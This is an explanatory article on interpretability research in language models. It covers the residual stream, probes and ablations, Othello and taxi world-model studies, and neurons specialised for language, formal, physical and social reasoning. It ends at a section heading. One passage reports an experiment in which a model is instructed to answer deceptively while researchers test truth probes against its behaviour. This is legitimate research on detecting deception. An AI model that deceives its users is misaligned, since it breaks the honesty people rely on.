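# Modules, shared concepts and the effect of image training inside large language models

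## What counts as a concept, a module and communication inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen, with the same internal design. Researchers who examine trained models have reported groups of neurons that matter mainly for one kind of task, even though engineers do not assign layers to tasks such as grammar or arithmetic. They have also reported internal concepts that many parts of a model use. Researchers also study whether training on images as well as text changes a model's internal picture of the world.

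In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish specialised parts that designers build into a system from those that emerge during training. In a plain transformer, any division of labour beyond the basic layer design has to emerge during training, so researchers have to look for it. What they find depends a good deal on what they agree to count as a concept or a module.

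### One sentence through the layers

A transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The dogs in my bedroom" by first cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here, each of the five words is one token. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list holds 768 numbers. At this stage, the fifth list carries information about the word "bedroom" and its place in the sentence, but nothing about dogs.

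Each layer then applies attention, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes a query from the numbers at the current position, plus a key and a value from the numbers at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds at the current position. Attention can therefore carry the fact that the subject is plural from "dogs" to "bedroom". The units of the feed-forward network are the model's neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds back a fixed pattern of numbers scaled by the result. One neuron might respond to a plural subject and add a pattern that favours "are".

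After the last layer, the model scores the list of numbers at the final position against every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb than the plural subject. This account is simplified, because real models spread the work over many heads and neurons.

Both steps add to the numbers at a position and never overwrite them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the consequence as an equation. Leaving out some rescaling, the list h at layer ℓ is

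h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feed-forward output)

where h(0) is the starting list for the token. This running total is the residual stream. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by learned weights and "writes" to it by adding its output. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the arrangement spares each layer from rebuilding everything useful from scratch, since it can make a small update to a state that persists. It also has a consequence for every later question about modules. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and that every component reads from it.

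### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that an observer can identify across contexts. It may match a human category, such as "dog" or "plural", or have no natural name.

Researchers have found some neurons that each stand for one concept, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that seem to have nothing in common. Much of the field therefore looks for directions instead, which are patterns across many numbers. Suppose the residual stream had only four numbers, and the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) stood for "plural". You could tell whether the subject was plural from a weighted sum of the four numbers, but not from any one of them. The activation (2, −1, 0, 3), for example, scores 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 3 on that direction. Adding more of the pattern should push the model towards "are", and subtracting it should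 push the model towards "is".

Storing concepts as directions could also let a model hold many more concepts than it has numbers, with little interference, provided that few of them are active at once. A list of 768 numbers has space for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses an exact chance level for such overlaps: the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in a stream of d numbers averages 1/d. With 768 numbers, that gives a typical cosine of about 0.04, where 1 means identical.

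The idea that language models do this is called the superposition hypothesis, and it is still unproven. Barez and colleagues note that a single neuron can represent several unrelated concepts even when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. They also list representations that no single direction captures, and treat directions as an approximation that works in some settings. For instance, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

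Another reason to distinguish neurons from directions is that the feed-forward network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron a natural unit to study. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Removing neurons and removing a direction from the stream are therefore interventions on different kinds of object, and their results may not agree.

"Persistent" also has several meanings. A concept can persist across layers, as when the information "plural" enters the stream at one position in an early layer and is still there many layers later. The additive design makes this easy, since information stays unless a later component cancels it. A concept can also persist across text positions, so that "plural" is present at "bedroom" as well as at "dogs". Attention has to carry it there, but a model may instead leave the information at the earlier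 position and fetch it only when needed. Finally, a concept can persist across inputs, so that the same direction marks a plural subject in "The dogs in my bedroom" and in "The reports on the desk". A pattern could last through every layer for one sentence and mean nothing in the next. Only persistence across inputs makes a pattern a concept as Barez and colleagues use the word.

### Reading a property and testing its use

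A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while running. To build one for number agreement, they would collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each sentence singular or plural, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information from which it can predict the label.

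A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task with random labels. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success would reflect its capacity to memorise. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on word identity, because particular words tend to belong to particular categories.

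The larger difficulty is that a probe may accurately detect a property that the model never uses. The residual stream keeps what components have added to it, including information left over from earlier steps. For example, a probe could probably recover the first letter of "bedroom" at that word's position, though the letter has no bearing on the choice between "is" and "are".

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene: they change the activations while the model runs and watch the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes or replaces a neuron's activity or a direction. For a neuron, they can set its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. For a direction w, they subtract from the activation h whatever part of it lies along w:

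h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction to remove is w = (1, 0). The product h · w is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and w · w is 1, so the part to subtract is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). This leaves (0, 4), which removes the information in the first number without changing the second. Removing a direction that spreads over several numbers changes all of them. For example, removing (1, 1) from the same activation leaves (−0.5, 0.5).

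Researchers can also test whether a model uses a number in an activation by replacing it, a technique called activation patching. Suppose the first number stands for "plural", and the singular sentence "The dog in my bedroom" produces the activation (−2, 5). A researcher can replace the −2 with the 3 from the plural sentence, which gives (3, 5), and then run the rest of the model. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the number carries information that the model uses to choose the verb.

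Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe reads and what a model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and took an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than chance would give. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about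 6% of answers, and removing random sets flipped about 1%.

The experiment covers one model and mainly one probe, and the difference between shared and probe-only directions narrows under a stricter check. When the team ranked directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, shared directions flipped 12% of answers, and directions that only the probe favoured still flipped 8.5%. Even so, the result supports the practical rule that a probe's weights are not enough to establish what a model relies on.

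Interventions can also mislead. If behaviour stays the same after a removal, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route. If behaviour collapses, the removal may have damaged something else. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can make random removals of the same size and check that the model still produces well-formed answers, as Tiwari and colleagues did.

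### Tests for modules and for communication

A module is a part of the model that is most active during one kind of task and whose removal harms that kind of task far more than others. The definition requires both because neither is enough evidence alone. Neurons that are most active during arithmetic may be responding to digits rather than calculating. If removing a part ruins arithmetic but spares conversation, arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill.

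Neuroscientists address this second problem with a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first ability and spares the second, and a different lesion does the reverse. Mahowald and colleagues describe an example. Some people with language deficits struggle to produce grammatical sentences but reason well about objects and events in pictures. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. Differences in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. A single removal that harms one task and spares another is weaker evidence, because the harmed task may just be harder.

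A stronger claim is that a module is encapsulated, meaning that it works largely without access to what other parts are computing. Every component of a transformer reads the same stream, but its weights determine which directions it responds to, and it can ignore nearly all the others. Wang compared, for pairs of attention heads in seven models, the directions that the earlier head writes with those that the later head reads. Alignment was far from chance in 70% to 89% of pairs, with some strongly aligned and others less aligned than chance would produce. Training can therefore shield one component from another, but this does not show whether it shields a whole group of neurons from the rest of the model. Finding that damage to a group impairs only arithmetic would not show this either, because the group could still take in everything else that the model is computing.

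Two parts of a transformer communicate if one writes content that the other reads, and changing that content changes what the second part does. The standard example is induction heads, which let a model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the text "Anna Petrov smiled. Anna", an early head records at the position of "Petrov" that the previous token was "Anna". When the model reaches the second "Anna", a later head finds that record and raises the probability of "Petrov". If a researcher changed the record to a different token, the later head should no longer find it.

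Such messages can take up very little of the stream. *Talking Heads* (2024) found signals between attention heads in subspaces of one or two dimensions and controlled them through interventions, though it found no equivalent for one of the three types of connection it examined. Wang deleted a two-dimensional subspace from each of six models, which removed 82% to 96% of their ability to copy by induction. In a separate test, ablating one group of closely matched heads removed 94.7% of a model's copying from context. These ablations matter because the map comes from the weights alone, so it shows which channels are open but not what passes through them on a given text.

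### The brain networks behind the comparison

Studies of specialisation in language models often take their categories from neuroscience. Four brain networks come up repeatedly, each a set of areas that respond together.

The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but according to Mahowald and colleagues it responds little during arithmetic, logic, music or the reading of computer code. Consistent with this, some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language through brain damage, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* also cites lesion studies in which damage to the network impaired language without causing deficits in other domains.

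The multiple-demand network is named for the many difficult tasks that engage it, including logic, mathematics and understanding code. Studies of formal reasoning in language models usually use this network as their reference point. Mahowald and colleagues report that the more damage patients have in these regions, the worse they do on tests of fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, scanned 52 people as they read sentences and lists of invented words under six sets of instructions. The language network responded to sentences under all six. The multiple-demand network responded to sentences and invented words alike when the instructions included a task, so a single reading experiment can engage two separate systems.

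The theory-of-mind network is active when people work out what someone else believes or wants. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* measured brain activity in 43 people during stories and dialogues, silent films and an explanatory text. The network's activity tracked material rich in mental states, with or without words, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly.

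The intuitive-physics network is the least well established of the four. Imaging studies have found frontal and parietal regions that respond more when people judge which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the colours of the same blocks. These regions overlap with the multiple-demand network, and Mahowald and colleagues list physical reasoning among the tasks that engage it. A search for separate "physics neurons" in a language model is therefore based on a division that is less clear in the brain than the one between language and reasoning.

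Global workspace theory concerns how specialised parts share what they compute. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace it to the psychologist Bernard Baars. The theory holds that the brain contains many fast, encapsulated processors for tasks such as vision or motor control. A workspace of limited capacity selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them, so that a person can report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, describe two signatures of this workspace. When a stimulus reaches awareness, activity rises abruptly after about a quarter of a second and spreads widely, which they call ignition. Because capacity is limited, attending to one thing can also keep another out of awareness.

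The residual stream resembles a workspace because every component can read it, but it is not selective. It carries routine information, such as the length of the current line, along with everything else. A workspace in a transformer would have to be a small part of the stream's contents with unusually wide influence. Researchers at Anthropic describe the J-space, a set of reportable concepts in their model Claude, in this way.

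### Three ways of adding images

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Developers build many of these models by attaching a separate image encoder to an ordinary language model, called the text backbone. The encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists to the length the backbone requires, and the model places them in the sequence beside the text tokens. Some designs instead feed the image in through extra attention layers. Image training can change how the model handles pure text only if it changes the backbone's weights, so training only the encoder and the connector leaves its handling of pure text exactly as it was.

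Another approach puts text and images into a shared vocabulary. An image tokeniser matches each region of a picture to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the entry's number becomes a token like any other. The model then learns to predict mixed sequences of words and image tokens. When a model learns from both kinds of data from the start, it has no earlier text-only version to compare it with, so researchers must train a separate text-only model or use an existing one that is only roughly similar.

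Unified models both interpret and generate images with one shared language backbone. Some generate images by predicting image tokens from a shared vocabulary, while others pass the backbone's activations to a separate generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. Many also use one encoder for interpreting images and a different representation for generating them. So even with a shared backbone, the information a model uses to make a picture may not be available when it answers a question in words.

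## A model trained only on game moves that tracks the board

A world representation is internal activity that tracks the state or structure of whatever a model's input describes. It is often unclear what that state should be for ordinary text, but in a board game a short program can compute it exactly after every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore trained a small transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules.

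In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game. A game's transcript lists only where each player moved, so to know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the current colour of each disc.

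The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship matches. In new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not just memorised games, they trained another version without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02%.

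### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which rely on weighted sums, misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only a little better than the 26.7% or more for the untrained copy. On the model trained on random games, a probe with one extra nonlinear step misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, against 26.2% for the untrained copy. Because the same kind of probe failed on the untrained activations, its accuracy must depend partly on what the model learned in training, and not only on the probe's ability to reconstruct the board from traces of the moves.

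To find out whether the model used this information, the team edited it. They took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe gave a different disc for that square. They repeated the edit through five successive layers, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they compared the model's most probable next moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12.

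They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach, and the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the model's training data led to such a board, so the model could not have been recalling one. Its predictions depended on the edited activations in the way the rules of Othello require.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels, although the failure had suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", which swap colours at every move. Black makes the odd-numbered moves, so at those positions black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours". At even-numbered positions, white discs are "mine".

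Consider the square D5, which starts with a white disc. Black opens at C5 and traps D5 against the black disc at E5, so D5 turns black. White can now reply at C4, which captures a different disc and leaves D5 black, or at C6, which captures D5 back. Suppose the model stores "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1 along one direction for this square:

| Latest move | Disc on D5 | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
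| Black at C5 | Black | Mine | +1 |
| White at C4 | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White at C6 instead | White | Mine | +1 |

A black disc gives +1 after black's move and −1 after white's. A linear probe for "black" has to give this value one fixed weight, so it cannot be right in both cases. A nonlinear probe can combine the value with information about whose move it was, which explains why the nonlinear probe had succeeded.

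With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the black and white labels. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. Some attention heads also follow the split between "mine" and "yours", attending at each position only to one player's moves.

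From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The internal board therefore influences the predictions even when the model seems to have another way of reaching them.

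Researchers have since repeated the result in other models and in Sudoku. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Llama 2. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that solved 97.5% of 150,000 new Sudoku puzzles. It represents the board by the groups of cells to which the rules apply, rather than with a separate feature for each cell as in Othello. Patching experiments confirmed that the model uses this representation. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a researcher who assumed the more obvious labels could have underestimated what the model represents.

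The link between the board a probe can read and the move the model chooses is not always so strong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attempts to build game sequences that push models into illegal moves. Attacks aimed at the board probe worked poorly, and training a model jointly with such a probe barely improved how often its moves were legal. When the model chose an illegal move, the board recovered by the probe was closer to the truth than the model's choice was. This gap between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses also appears in models trained on images.

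### Places and dates in ordinary text

Game transcripts follow a small set of fixed rules, while general language models learn from text on many subjects. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether such models encode where real places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and repeated it on four smaller datasets covering places in the United States, places in New York City, works of art and news headlines.

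Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. Probes on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations in New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better.

A probe can predict the coordinates of places accurately even if the model does not represent location. Suppose the model only represents which country a place is in, with one direction for France, another for Japan and so on. The probe could learn during its own training that "France" means about 46° north and 2° east, and put every French town there. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true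 location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and noted that a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same result.

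Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on individual neurons to test whether the model uses this kind of information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, for example, they found a neuron whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model predicted different decades to complete sentences of the form "was written in 19" about one song, one film and one book. This shows that later layers use the neuron's output to predict dates, but not that the model reasons with a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjectured that their findings were part of a larger causal model of the world.

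More recent work has found a simpler source for much of what they decoded. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. A name's vector is just the average of its words' vectors. On the same places and people, these vectors predicted coordinates with R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 and death years with values of 0.42 to 0.57. Names of towns in one region appear near similar words for food, weather and government, and names of people from one century appear near the vocabulary of their time, so word associations alone contain rough information about location and date.

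Llama 2 still did considerably better, mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between people or places with the same name. These vectors matched Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model on death years and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such results. It proves that, in word-vector models, simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce curved map-like sheets and timelines. The same appears to be true in larger models.

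This does not affect the time-neuron experiment, because static vectors have no later layers to intervene on. But it does make an accurate probe weaker evidence that a model contains a map. For Othello, researchers showed that changing one square in the model's representation of the board changed exactly the moves that depended on that square. The time-neuron experiment is less specific, and it concerns dates rather than the location of a city.

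### Good prediction from many local rules

A model could also predict well by combining many narrow rules. In Othello, one such rule might be that B4 is probably legal if the opponent has just played C4 and D4 is full. Thousands of these rules could cover nearly every position in training without giving the model a general understanding of the game. Two studies from 2024, one on an Othello model and one on arithmetic, described what they found as "bags of heuristics".

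But a model can follow local rules and also represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, to describe what individual neurons do. The paper also accepts the account that Othello-GPT first updates its representation of the board and then predicts moves from it. The Sudoku model likewise has components that each check one local constraint and read from a shared representation of the puzzle. The two views differ on whether the structure is available for anything besides the task the model was trained on.

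Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tuned a trained model on a small set of new examples whose answers depended only on the true state, then examined its answers on other examples. In Othello, they gave each board an arbitrary answer of 0 or 1. If the model relied on the board, two different games that led to the same position should get the same answer, and games that led to different positions should often get different ones.

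Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer gave matching answers for the same board 70% of the time and differing answers for different boards 62% of the time. A copy with no prior training on Othello scored 71% and 84%. By this measure, training on millions of games had not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board. It was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba models, another type, to write out the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves.

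Their best-known test concerns planets. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of future positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The team searched for the formula that best described them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, never Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

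### A second look at the orbits and a street map

Two replies from 2026 accept that these models failed but disagree about why. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The transformer therefore had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the released model's token embeddings, they reached an R² of only 0.86. The model's positions were therefore too rough for it to compute the distances that Newton's law needs.

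They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these models represented depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the pattern reversed, and the force reached 0.999. A standard approximation from mechanics shows why. For a short time step Δt,

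next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two of a planet's positions must compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given 100 can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone did not favor computing forces.

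This reply shows that a transformer can fail to learn the structure researchers look for and yet learn another that is just as orderly. It does not show that the original model had learned Kepler's ellipses. The new experiments used simpler data, in which the sun's pull was the same for every planet, so they could not test whether a model would learn the role of the sun's mass. They also used only probes, with no interventions to check whether the model used the force or the ellipse.

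The other reply does include interventions. In 2024, a team that included Vafa trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but when the team reconstructed a street map from its routes, the result was full of streets that do not exist. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same model and found a largely accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the model turn towards the destination from the new position in at least one case.

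According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appeared because the model packs the directions for 4,516 intersections into a small part of the residual stream, where many of them overlap. Training rides started nine moves from the destination, but test rides started a median of 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far off, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. This happened on 8.5% of test rides, enough to fill the reconstructed map with false streets. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the signal for a wrong but related intersection was stronger than the signal for the true one, and removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%.

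Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the overlap is not random. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can recover its position from earlier steps. This resembles the grouping by legal next moves that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello. In the Manhattan taxi model, however, the grouping exists alongside a detailed map, so evidence of grouping does not by itself show that the finer distinctions are missing. Beckmann and colleagues explained failures on the 2024 tests, but it remains open whether the taxi model would do better than the Othello models if fine-tuned on a new task.

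Even on its own task, the model needs a separate "goal compass" as well as the map. Beckmann and colleagues found this circular pattern, which encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

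## Separate sets of neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning

In the Manhattan taxi model, turning legally and heading for a destination depended partly on different parts of the model. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six general language models, which have far more abilities, to see whether they use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about people and reasoning about physical objects. The human brain appears to use different networks for these.

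The models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues gave them 46 tasks. Eight are language tasks, such as giving the plural of an invented word. Twenty test formal reasoning through arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Nine are about physical events, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine are about what people feel, want, believe or ought to do.

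Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. In one physical task, a torch shines either on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel knife blade, which reflects it. In one social task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Ali feels.

### Finding the neurons that matter for a sum

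One pair in the addition task is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with answers 101 and 102. Researchers could measure how much a neuron contributes to the choice between these answers with activation patching. They would run the model on 86 + 15, replace the neuron's activity with its activity from 86 + 16, and see how far the answer moves from 101 towards 102. But the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons in its feed-forward networks, so testing them one by one would take 1.3 million runs for a single pair.

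Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It needs only the activations from the two sums and one backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training to work out how each part of a network affects its output. For each neuron,

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on the first sum and 1 on the second, and each extra unit of activity raises that preference by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so giving the neuron its activity from the second sum should reduce the preference by about 0.4. This is an estimate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, which is only roughly true in a nonlinear network.

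A neuron needs both factors to get a high score. If it responds strongly to the change from 15 to 16 but does not affect the answer, it scores zero. It also scores zero if it is equally active for both sums, even if the model could not add without it. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that respond differently to the two problems and affect the answer, and it can miss neurons that play the same role in every sum.

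Han and colleagues calculated these scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over all the pairs in a task. For each task, they listed the 0.1% of the model's neurons with the highest positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### How much the lists overlap

The team compared two tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If two lists of 2,000 neurons have 457 in common, they contain 3,543 different neurons, and the overlap is 457 / 3,543 = 12.9%. For lists of the same size, an overlap of 3.0% means about 117 neurons in common.

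| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in the same domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

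The last two columns come from the ablations described below. In all six models, overlap was higher within domains (11.1% to 14.2%) than across them (2.3% to 3.5%). Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. Its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The domains do share some neurons, though. Two lists of 2,000 neurons drawn at random from two million would have only about two in common, far fewer than the overlap of 117. The domains also share layers: most of the listed neurons for all four are in the middle and later layers, and only the language neurons are also common in the early layers.

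### Changing the neurons while the model works

Attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues checked them with ablations. They ran the model on one task, such as predicting the output of a program, and changed only the neurons listed for a different task, such as addition. They replaced those neurons' activity with the values from the alternative version of the program. If the neurons matter for both tasks, the model's answer should shift towards the output of the alternative version.

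The team did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. Changing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in the remaining domains. Changing neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is a strict double dissociation between language and the other domains, because each set of changes harmed a different ability.

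The average loss of 25.9 points is weighted heavily towards formal reasoning, because 20 of the 46 tasks are formal and these make up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

The evidence for a separate set of neurons is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from the other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as disabling social neurons did, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.146). The nine social tasks range from recognising joy to judging whether opening a sibling's parcel is appropriate, so they may not depend on one common mechanism.

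The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the neurons' original activity. Values from the alternative problem actively point to the wrong answer, so the researchers repeated the test in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average activity instead. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. Losses in other domains also shrank, to about 0.6 points, so the harm was still selective. The model kept most of each ability without the specific signal from these neurons, although they can mislead it when they carry the wrong information.

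In a less formal check, the team asked the same model a single question, how heat changes a rubber band, and set a much larger share of neurons, 5%, to zero. When they silenced its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but correctly described the band's weaker pull. It wrote grammatical sentences but reached false conclusions when they silenced its physical-reasoning neurons instead.

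### Could the tasks themselves produce the pattern?

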